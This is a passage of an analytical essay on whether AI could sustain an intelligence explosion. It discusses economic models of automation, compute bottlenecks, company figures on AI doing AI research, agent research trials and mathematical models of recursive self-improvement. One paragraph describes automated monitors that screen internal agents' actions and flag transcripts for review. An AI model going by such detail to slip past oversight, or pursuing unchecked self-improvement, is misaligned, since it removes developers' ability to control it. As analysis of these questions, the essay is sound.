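When σ is 0.5, the formula gives the same 4.8 as Amdahl's, because the two are then identical. When σ is below 1, human and machine work are complements, and even unlimited machine work produces limited output. Above 1, they are substitutes, and machines can replace people entirely. At exactly 1, people are strictly necessary, because nothing is produced without them, but output can still grow without limit as machine work increases.

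*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies this kind of function to AI research and treats research tasks as complements. In its model, better technology lets the same chips do more research and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Because the tasks are complements, the first effect alone can speed up research only up to a limit. Going past that limit requires AI to take over more kinds of tasks.

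### Weak links in the US economy

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, uses a similar function to study automation in the US. In their model, output requires many different tasks, and companies use either a machine or a person for each one, whichever is cheaper. Machines can therefore replace people completely within a task, but extra output from a fast task can't make up for a slow one. Slow tasks that hold back the rest are called weak links.

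Jones and Tonetti set σ between tasks at 0.3, citing studies that mostly find values of 0.3 to 0.7 for capital and labour. They also cite the fall in the share of US business income that goes to computers, from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even as computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen.

To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti had OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI research tool, list essential business tasks and estimate how far machines had taken over each one. By these estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over a little under 2% of the remaining human tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti infer that machines' productivity at their tasks has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's at theirs. If machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of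 later growth in total factor productivity would not have happened.

These results depend heavily on an AI system's estimates of economic history, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". When they halve the estimated rate of automation, the 3.6 points fall to 0.1.

The assumed σ matters just as much. Suppose machines became infinitely productive at thinking tasks that account for a third of the economy. Total output would rise by just under 20% if σ were 0.3, but it would more than triple if σ were 0.75.

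In Jones and Tonetti's model of the future, automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. They make two forecasts, one in which past trends continue and one in which machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. The figures come from the version of 29 March 2026, in which they warn that the numbers may change.

| | Past trends continue | Everything improves like computers |
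| --- | --- | --- |
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Economic growth at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% a year in 2075 | 9.6% a year in 2040 |
| If machines can eventually do every task | Explosive growth, but not for at least 75 years | Infinite income before 2060 |
| If people always have to do 3% of tasks | Growth eventually falls towards 0.5% a year | No infinite income |

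The forecasts have changed between versions. Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), which summarizes a talk about the February version, reports that full automation would lead to infinite income in about two centuries. By 1 May, the fast forecast for 2040 had risen from 9.6% to 13% in the slides for Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026).

In this model, people set the pace of growth for decades, even though machines do most of the tasks. Whether growth eventually explodes depends on whether machines ever do the last 3% of tasks. Jones and Tonetti don't claim to know if they will, and consider several possibilities because the historical data don't show which is right.

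Their examples of tasks that people will probably do for decades include running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. A shortage of people for such work limits economic growth, but it doesn't directly delay a new chip. But in the model, research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so every weak link in the economy also slows research. The forecasts may therefore be reasonable for income but understate how quickly AI research could speed up.

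*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) makes a similar criticism of an earlier version of the model, which forecast that output would be 4% higher by 2040. The model combines ideas about AI with all other ideas in a single stock, so it can't represent AI systems that improve AI in particular. The March version has the same limitation, because its fast forecast changes the rate of improvement but not this structure.

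Coey also objects that new ideas in the model improve machines at all tasks at once, while in practice companies would target their research at whatever was holding them back. This could strengthen weak links faster than the model allows. But companies had the same incentive throughout the 20th century, and the measured automation rate of about 2% a year already reflects their efforts. The objection is stronger if AI makes this targeted research much more effective.

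Similarly, Coey doubts that relationships estimated from decades of data will still hold after recent progress in AI. For example, AI might help scientists combine earlier findings, so that each discovery would help later ones more. He suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers could grow with investment in AI, and tasks that people and machines do together. He admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

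Jones gives two examples of how long the last tasks can take to automate. Self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after a US government competition for them in 2005. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Radiologists do much besides read scans, and Jones argues that automating most of the tasks in a job can make the remaining ones more valuable. Both examples mainly show that automation can take decades, since neither job contains a task that machines could obviously never do.

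In the paper that shares its title with the slides, Jones observes that computers calculate very quickly, while people still decide what to calculate and which hypothesis to test. People can be necessary to those decisions in two ways. Machines might learn to pick the most informative experiment, but having people decide which results are worth having is more like choosing to keep them in charge.

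### Nordhaus's tests

A long delay should leave signs in economic data. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, by the economist William Nordhaus (2017), proposes ways to look for them. Nordhaus defines an economic singularity as growth of more than 20% a year, and argues that faster computers can produce one only if "information capital", such as computers and software, can readily replace other inputs. He uses aircraft to illustrate the difference between needing a few people and needing none, since going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to zero makes it infinite.

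In his example, the number of workers is constant, information capital becomes 10% more productive each year and σ is 1.25. Growth gradually accelerates and exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. He derives tests from this model of whether the US was approaching a singularity, using data that mostly end between 2012 and 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result | Evidence |
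| --- | --- | --- |
| σ between capital and labour is above 1 | Ambiguous | Estimates are close to 1 |
| Productivity growth is accelerating | Negative | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive | Up almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Negative | The ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 |
| Information capital is a growing share of all capital | Positive | But it would take over a century to dominate |
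| Better computers are causing unmeasured productivity gains, which show up in other industries | Negative | No broad acceleration outside information technology |

Nordhaus calculates that growth would pass 20% a year once capital received about 80% of income. At the recent pace, that would happen around 2100, give or take 20 years. Newer data don't suggest an earlier date. Jones and Tonetti put capital's share at 33% in 2000 and 42% in 2023, a rise of about 0.4 points a year.

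These are good reasons to think the US economy wasn't close to explosive growth, but the projected dates are much less reliable. Nordhaus extends current trends in a straight line, although his own model predicts that growth will accelerate. An economy heading for a singularity could look ordinary for decades. One commenter in a forum discussion, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, objects that Nordhaus uses a fairly small amount of recent data and makes strong assumptions about how technology would change the economy.

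The tests also provide little evidence about an intelligence explosion. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* notes that growth accelerates in Nordhaus's model even though the rate of innovation never changes. It accelerates because information capital helps produce more information capital, not because machines take over research. If AI started to improve itself rapidly inside a few companies, national statistics might not show it until those companies' products had spread.

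Nordhaus published the final version in 2021, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* has adopted his six indicators. The lab expects capital to account for a rising share of the cost of both research and production in a transition to growth driven by machines. A rising share of research costs would be a more direct sign that research no longer depended on people.

### Limits that aren't people

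Even if machines could do every human task, some steps in building AI would remain slow. A silicon wafer takes about three months to pass through a leading chip factory, and a new factory takes years to build. Connecting a data centre to the electricity grid can also take years. Training a large AI model takes weeks or months, and nobody knows exactly how well a new method works at full scale until someone tries it.

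Amdahl's law also applies to these limits. Suppose developing a new model takes six months of research and then three months of training. If the research becomes 100 times faster, the whole cycle shrinks from nine months to just over three, so it is only about 2.9 times as fast. Training would still take three months, even if people did none of the work.

Some physical limits loosen over time. Nordhaus notes that ENIAC, an early electronic computer, needed about 150 kilowatts, while a desktop computer used about 75 watts and was vastly faster. By his rough estimate, the energy needed per calculation had fallen by a factor of ten trillion. But as computing has become cheaper, companies have done far more of it, so electricity can still run short.

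Physical limits also include the number of available workers. Construction workers have to build a new data centre, and electricians have to wire it. If there are too few electricians, the electricity shortage is partly a shortage of people. This changes only if robots can do the same work.

Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post responding to Jones's talk, predicts that they will do so around 2030. In that case, the remaining weak links would mostly be things like energy, and σ between human and machine work would no longer matter much. The post also predicts economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, more than twice Jones's fast forecast. The point about weak links is sound, but the date is speculative because it depends on the rapid progress METR has measured on software tasks carrying over to physical ones.

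### Can more researchers replace computing power?

AI companies need computing power for research as well as for training the models they release, because researchers test ideas by running experiments. A company with millions of AI researchers could make rapid progress with its existing chips if good researchers can make up for running fewer experiments. Otherwise, most of those AI researchers would be waiting for computing time.

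*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumed that σ between computing power and scientists was 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared changes in each company's computing power per employee with changes in wages and the price of computing. If a company buys much more computing power per employee when computing gets cheaper, computing power and employees are probably substitutes.

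Their first calculation gives a σ of 2.58. At that value, halving the price of computing leads a company to use about six times as much computing power per researcher. The second gives −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and implies that extra researchers are almost useless without extra experiments. (A value below zero is impossible in the model.)

The difference comes from what counts as an input to research. The first calculation uses computing power itself, while the second uses the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. As those models grow, each such experiment takes more computing power. In this invented example, wages stay the same.

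| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price of a unit of computing power | $100 | $50 |
| Units needed for one full-scale experiment | 1 | 10 |
| Price of one full-scale experiment | $100 | $500 |
| Computing power per researcher | 1 unit | 10 units |
| Full-scale experiments per researcher | 1 | 1 |

The same company behaviour can support opposite conclusions, depending on the unit of measurement. The price of computing power halved and the company bought ten times as much per researcher, so it seems to have easily substituted computing power for researchers. But the price of an experiment rose fivefold and the company still ran as many per researcher as before, so it apparently couldn't replace experiments with people.

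Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which calculation is right. The first uses better data, but adding the size of training runs to the analysis completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if the first calculation were correct.

The data also include only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff, and many wages come from job advertisements and similar sources. The biggest problem is that Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing. They assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-scale experiments a company could run the same for every company and year, so the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

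Even a reliable estimate might not hold for AI systems doing research. Many experiments can be small if their results predict what will happen at full scale. If AI systems became better than people at designing and interpreting small experiments, they could get more out of the same chips. The past behaviour of four companies can't show how much more, or whether AI could sustain its own acceleration, which also depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

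A low σ would make a rapid intelligence explosion in software less likely, but it wouldn't mean that people remain necessary. In Whitfill and Wu's model, an AI system that can fully replace a human researcher adds to the supply of research labour. If computing power is the limit, adding a thousand people helps as little as adding a thousand copies of the AI. Doubters who point to shortages of chips or electricity have a good argument that progress will be slower than Good's loop suggests, but they still have to show which work only people can do.

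## How much of the work of building AI is now done by AI

Premise 3 of the doubters' argument is that each advance still requires some work that only people can do. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published detailed figures on how much of their own work AI does. The figures vary widely because they measure different things. AI can write most of a company's code without choosing what the company researches, and it can do a great deal of research without making AI improve much faster.

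### Code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that in May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the shared codebase the company runs on. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code, that share was in the low single digits. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

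Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of their quality. Some of the code also does work that people would never have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would probably never have had an engineer spend four years on it, so it gained the fixes but didn't save that time.

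Staff give a lower estimate. In March, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

Such surveys can also be used to play down what AI can do. In February, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily take over the jobs of its entry-level researchers. METR (2026) reviewed that argument and found that the staff survey behind it was weak evidence, because it covered only 16 employees, because of how it framed its questions, and because well-calibrated answers are hard to get. METR also objected that AI could speed up research substantially before it automated all of it.

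### Tasks

Completed tasks are a better guide than lines of code. Anthropic sorts its employees' Claude Code sessions by difficulty. On the hardest problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. Claude itself judges whether a session succeeded, meaning that the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction.

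One such session began after a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the cause, which took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. The engineer didn't know the answer in advance, but someone had already identified the problem, and it was easy to tell when Claude had solved it.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take an experienced researcher several days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

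The intern needs a lot of direction, according to OpenAI's data. Over the previous six months, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. Those tasks are shorter than the longest ones in the definition. The figure includes older models, so the newest agents may need less help.

OpenAI also reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the ratio shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that runs for eight hours adds a workday to the total even if it finds nothing useful. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote, and people still set priorities and judged which results to pursue.

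### Research that Claude "leads"

To track automation across the whole research process, Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks that AI companies do, from deciding what to work on to keeping computers running. It rates AI's part in each from 0 to 5.

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Nothing | Everything |
| 1 | Looks things up or polishes text now and then | Work much as before |
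| 2, "assists" | Speeds up parts of the task | Do most of the work and review everything |
| 3, "collaborates" | Does large parts of the task | Direct it closely, make the decisions and put the parts together |
| 4, "leads" | Completes most of the task from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| 5, "autonomous" | Does the whole task | Little or nothing |

Anthropic used this scale to build an index of its own research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, so at least 64% was at level 3. Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

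By Anthropic's own measure, premise 3 was still true in August 2026. But the index is imprecise. Anthropic's models did the rating, using Slack messages and other internal records, and they may have overstated Claude's contribution. Decisions that people make in conversation may also leave no record. Epoch AI describes its ratings as quite subjective. The difference between levels 3 and 4 depends on how closely someone directs the work, and most of Anthropic's work falls just below level 4. If the ratings had become slightly more lenient between February and August, the measured share of work that Claude leads could have risen a lot without much change in how people worked.

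AI's share can also rise without people doing any less. If people at a company lead 100 projects and Claude leads 35 more that nobody had time for, Claude leads 26% of the total. Anthropic's 800 bug fixes were extra work of this kind.

On the other hand, agents can work with little human supervision. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Mint reports that an automated monitor checks every action before an agent takes it. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. These systems check for dangerous behaviour rather than bad research, but they show that people don't need to see most of what the agents do.

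### Two unpublished papers

Anthropic and OpenAI mostly measured how well AI helps their own staff. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) independently tested whether an agent could answer a research question with almost no help. They took the questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published, so the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training or looked them up. The researchers who wrote the papers had spent months on the same questions, and they graded the agents' work.

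The team calls this a "shadow evaluation". It has advantages over submitting AI-written papers to a conference, where review is unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results suggested that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the process were repeated. A company can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that are accepted.

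One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for analysing tables is receiving data unlike what it was built to handle. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in credits for using the model, additional credits for experiments, and full web access. It could start other agents to help and get comments on its drafts from AI reviewers.

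The agents did nearly all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. During the runs, people fixed a bug in the agent software, extended the deadline from five days to six and asked for a more readable rewrite. Before the test, 9 of 11 of the team's collaborators had expected the agents to do worse, getting stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

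The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper got a 2 and the tables paper got a 1. David Africa, an author of the original personas paper, called the agent's experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen, an author of the original tables paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals inside the model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal would.

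Both reviewers found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents tested these ideas on small datasets that were artificial or hand-picked, and gave up on the most ambitious ones after weak tests. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours. With 110 hours left before the original deadline, it wrote a paper about its negative result instead of trying a new approach.

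The agents also made poor use of criticism. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and raised many of the problems that the human experts later raised. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but they didn't start again with better experiments. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Both papers also ran onto a tenth page, past the limit of nine, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

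If AI reviewers can recognise good research, developers could use their verdicts to train better research agents. But because both papers were poor, Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the reviewers recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper.

The team repeated the test on tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software to check that the results didn't depend on one model or one piece of software. The agent found a realistic dataset, which was an improvement, but its experiments were again too small and it made no new contribution. It also made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days and leaving almost 100 hours unused.

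Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had failed. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for thinking runaway self-improvement is unlikely soon. They published the reviews so others can check their interpretation.

The results could also soon be out of date. Test runs with the model's reasoning switched off had produced much worse papers, so better reasoning seems to help. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model at the time because Anthropic had limited that model's abilities in AI research. Still, models designed useless tests for METR, which suggests that newer models haven't clearly overcome the weakness.

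### Research with a score to improve

Agents have done much better when they could measure their own success. In April 2026, Anthropic had a group of Claude agents study whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Their score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers.

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of questions right and the strong model could get 80%. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that 20-point gap in a week, which in this example would raise the strong model to 64.6%. The agents closed 97%, which would raise it to 79.4%.

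The agents worked a combined 800 hours, about ten times as much as two people work in a 40-hour week. They used about $18,000 of computing power, so the comparison isn't between equal amounts of work. Their result also didn't carry over cleanly to models as large as the ones Anthropic releases. But the agents designed every experiment themselves. In another Anthropic study, automated researchers mitigated all ten of the alignment failures they targeted (cases of AI models behaving in ways their developers don't want).

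These results are compatible with those of Kirgis and colleagues, because the tasks were different. In the supervision project, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, so the agents could try an idea, see whether the score rose and try another. Work on a known alignment failure gives similar feedback, because researchers can test whether the model still misbehaves. The agents in the NeurIPS test had no such score, so they had to decide what evidence would answer the question and whether a disappointing result meant the idea was wrong or the experiment was too small.

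The importance of this weakness depends on how much of AI development is like the NeurIPS test. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and that major new ideas come years apart. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended research. If Anthropic is right, agents could do most of the work without being good at choosing research questions. People would still be necessary for the occasional major idea, but they might not slow progress much between those ideas.

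Some evidence also suggests that AI's research judgment is improving. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course during an investigation. It showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared the model's suggestion with the human's. It preferred the suggestion from the best model in November 2025 51% of the time, and the suggestion from the best model in April 2026 64% of the time.

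But Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher's choice could have been better. In another 127 cases, where the researcher's next step was already good, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude could therefore be useful as a second opinion and still do worse than the researcher if it made every decision. Chess went through a similar stage, when people and programs played better together than either did alone.

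### More code than finished software

Studies of software developers also show that speeding up one kind of work can have a much smaller effect on the final product. In a study of 802 developers, He et al. found that the amount of work they merged roughly doubled with AI. Merged work is a better measure than raw code because it has become part of a project, but it isn't yet a new or better product.

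Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised developers' coding activity by as much as 180%. But it raised the number of releases, the finished versions that developers make available to users, by only 30%.

Amdahl's law gives one possible explanation. If coding had taken up about 36% of the time behind each release, making it 2.8 times as fast and changing nothing else would speed up releases 1.3-fold. The rest of the time would go to deciding what to build, testing it and fixing its problems, so even infinitely fast coding would raise the rate of releases by only about 56%. Each release may also have become larger, in which case the number of releases understates the gain, or some of the extra coding may have produced things nobody needed.

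AI companies have run into similar limits. As Anthropic's engineers produced more code, human review became a bottleneck. Claude now also checks every proposed change. Anthropic estimates that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, so automated review helps but can't yet replace other checks.

### Delegation and progress

In September 2026, Arvind Narayanan, a co-author of both *Could AI slow science?* and the NeurIPS test, argued that delegating tasks to AI doesn't amount to faster progress. The tasks left to people can limit the overall pace.

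OpenAI partly agrees. It expects overall progress to be slower than its figures on code and experiments might suggest, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any other month since it began counting in January 2025. But its computing power also grew, so AI agents may not account for all of the increase.

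In a July keynote at an AI conference, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan compares adopting AI to electrifying factories. When factory owners first tried replacing their steam engines with electric generators, they didn't get the gains they hoped for. It took 40 years to work out how to reorganise factories around electric power. He expects most organisations to need decades to adapt to AI in the same way. AI companies may adapt faster than factories did, because they build the tools themselves and can change their software overnight.

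The available figures support Narayanan's distinction, since progress seems to have sped up much less than code output, but they are consistent with delegation having some effect. Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code as in 2024, and its researchers estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. METR found that capability scores at Anthropic had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. These figures cover different periods, and Naam disputes how much of the acceleration came from AI.

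The main reply to Narayanan is that the human share of the work has been shrinking quickly. By Anthropic's index, the share of its research that Claude didn't lead fell from about 99% to 74% in six months. If it kept falling at the same percentage rate, it would halve about every 14 months. In the US economy as a whole, the human share of research would only need to halve every 13 years to keep the amount of human research work constant. But AI companies would need faster automation than that, because they have expanded their research much faster than the rest of the economy has.

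This comparison exaggerates the fall in human work, because people still supervise the work Claude leads. If supervising a task takes a quarter as long as doing it, moving 26% of the work to Claude would cut human work by about a fifth. At that rate, human work would halve in a little over a year and a half, which is still very fast, but the remaining tasks may take longer to automate. Agents probably took over the work with the clearest measures of success first, and more of what remains requires the judgment that the agents in the NeurIPS test lacked. Anthropic replies that AI may eventually acquire judgment too, as it acquired the ability to explain jokes.

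## Whether AI research could sustain its own acceleration

Premise 4 of the doubters' argument is that machines will not take over work faster than it gets harder. Good's loop could keep itself going only if each improvement in AI produced enough extra research to find the next improvement at least as quickly, even though the next one is harder to find. AI does a fast-growing share of the research at Anthropic and OpenAI, but that doesn't show that its improvements meet this condition.

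### When the loop speeds up

In the research equation, the growth rate of technology depends on research effort, S, and on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI systems do all the research and companies stop adding computing power. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that when A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort is then S = C × A, where C is the fixed amount of computing power, and the equation becomes:

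growth rate of A = α × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

Since α and C are constant, whether the growth rate rises or falls depends only on the exponent λ − β. Doubling A multiplies the effect of research by 2^λ and the difficulty of further progress by 2^β. The growth rate rises if λ is larger than β, falls if λ is smaller, and stays constant if the two are equal, which makes growth exponential.

In the table, λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

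| β | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 17 months | 4 years | 23 years | 75 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 9.7 months | 5.2 months | 8 weeks | 4.7 years |

With β at 1.5, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the last. AI keeps improving, but a thousandfold gain takes about 75 times as long as the first doubling. With β at 0.7, each doubling takes 0.81 times as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings fit into about 5.3 times the length of the first. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but diminishing returns prevent an explosion only if they are strong enough to outweigh the growing number of AI researchers.

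Researchers can test the condition without knowing λ and β separately, because when effort and technology both grow steadily, λ/β equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. The ratio is how many times technology doubles each time effort doubles, and the loop accelerates if the ratio is above 1. Figures from Bloom and colleagues give about 5 for computer chips and about 0.35 for the US economy. The two values show how much the ratio varies from one technology to another, though neither measures AI software.

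No real process would follow the formula to infinity. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* describes accelerating growth as always being part of an S-curve in practice, because returns worsen as a system approaches a limit. Even the best possible software would need some minimum amount of computing for a given task. The important question is how much AI improves before it nears such a limit. If β stayed at 0.7 for ten doublings and then rose sharply, the singularity would never arrive, but AI software would still have become a thousand times as efficient in under five years.

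### What happens when each round takes time

The formula treats improvement as continuous, but AI companies improve their systems in rounds. Someone has to design, train and test a new model before it can help build the next one. The philosopher Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that working in rounds changes the mathematics a great deal.

Under the hyperbolic rule dA/dt = A², with A starting at 1 and time in years, A becomes infinite after one year if improvement is continuous. If each generation of AI instead takes a year to build and adds A² to the level, A is 2 after one year, then 6, 42 and 1,806. That is faster than exponential growth, but A is finite at every date. A also stays finite under any other rule if every generation takes a year.

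For A to become infinite, the time per generation has to shrink towards zero fast enough that the total time stays finite. If successive generations take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months and so on (12 months divided by the number of the generation), their total length grows without limit, so there is no singularity however much each generation adds. If each generation instead takes half as long as the last (12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on), infinitely many fit into two years, and there is a singularity even if each adds only 1 to A. Chalmers's speed explosion works in theory because each doubling of computing speed in his example halves the time until the next. Ord traces the idea to a 1985 paper by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff.

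Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. An AI system might redesign the software tools around it in seconds, but developing a better training method takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. The fastest kinds of improvement affect only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so they would probably run out unless the slower ones advanced too.

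Suppose, in the case with β at 0.7, that each generation doubles A and takes at least three months to build. The doublings get shorter for about four years, by which time A has risen 128-fold. After that, A doubles every three months, which is a 16-fold increase each year. The acceleration has ended and there is no singularity, but progress is far faster than at the start. Ord considers this kind of path plausible, with exponential growth at human speed, then acceleration, then exponential growth at machine speed and finally a plateau.

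His results also imply that a singularity would be hard to recognise in advance. If AI improved by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after and so on, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), where t is in months. It would never become infinite, though many people would conclude from the first three months that growth was hyperbolic. Measuring the returns to research over a few years couldn't show whether a singularity was coming either, because the returns might improve or worsen later.

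Small measurement errors matter too. With λ at 1, a β of 0.95 leads to a singularity but a β of 1.05 doesn't. If the first doubling takes a year, the first ten take 8.6 years with the lower β and 11.7 with the higher one. The fifth doubling would take 10 months with the lower β and 14 with the higher, and measures of AI progress are much too imprecise to distinguish the two.

The choice of formula matters even without separate generations. If dA/dt is proportional to A × log(A), growth is doubly exponential and has no singularity, as in Kendiukhov's second model. Ord suggests this could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each one benefits a little from the others' work, because output per researcher might then rise with the logarithm of A.

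He also notes that models like these describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. They could therefore understate the possible progress, because AI systems could also make their successors more intelligent. But more labour might not help much with tasks that have no clear measure of success, and the agents in the NeurIPS test did badly on those tasks.

### An estimate based on recent trends

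The condition that λ exceeds β assumes that AI already does all the research and that quantity can make up for quality. Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, objects to the second assumption, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* therefore holds that the loop requires both efficiency and capability to improve quickly enough. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power can do on tasks that AI has already taken over. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency gains alone run into a limit because research tasks are complements, and capability gains alone would force companies to spread the same amount of AI labour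 over more tasks.

The capability condition is close to a mathematical version of premise 4. It requires the share of work that only people can do to shrink fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of research. How fast it must shrink depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61. At that value, even unlimited AI labour can support only a limited amount of research. Halving the human-only share raises that limit about sixfold, because people can concentrate on the remaining tasks.

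For each condition, he estimates a ratio like λ/β, which has to be above 1.

| | Efficiency | Capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Central estimate | 1.07 | 3.45 |
| 95% interval | 0.45 to 2.52 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Simulations with a ratio above 1 | 56% | 85% |

Tadepalli measures efficiency by combining four estimates of how quickly better software reduces the computing power needed for a given result. Together they imply that the same computing power does about 2.5 times as much each year. He measures research effort by staff numbers at leading AI companies, which have grown about 2.4-fold a year. Efficiency has therefore grown only slightly faster than research effort, which gives the ratio of 1.07.

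For capability, he starts with METR's finding that time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to computing power, which the model holds constant. He then uses the lengths of 96 METR tasks to estimate that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research that only people could do before.

Because the inputs are uncertain, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing the values from ranges that cover the published evidence. Both the capability condition and the efficiency condition held in 49% of the simulations, which would mean a self-sustaining acceleration with no extra chips or people. Only the capability condition held in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is the share of simulations above the threshold given those ranges, not the probability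 of an intelligence explosion.

Efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty. Knowing its exact rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to a self-sustaining acceleration, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

The four estimates behind this input range from a gain of about 9% a year to a 3.2-fold gain a year. The highest is based on the falling price of running openly available models. The lowest leaves out improvements whose benefits grow with computing power, and these account for most of the gain between 2012 and 2023. Leaving them out may be appropriate here, because they would probably add less if computing power stopped growing.

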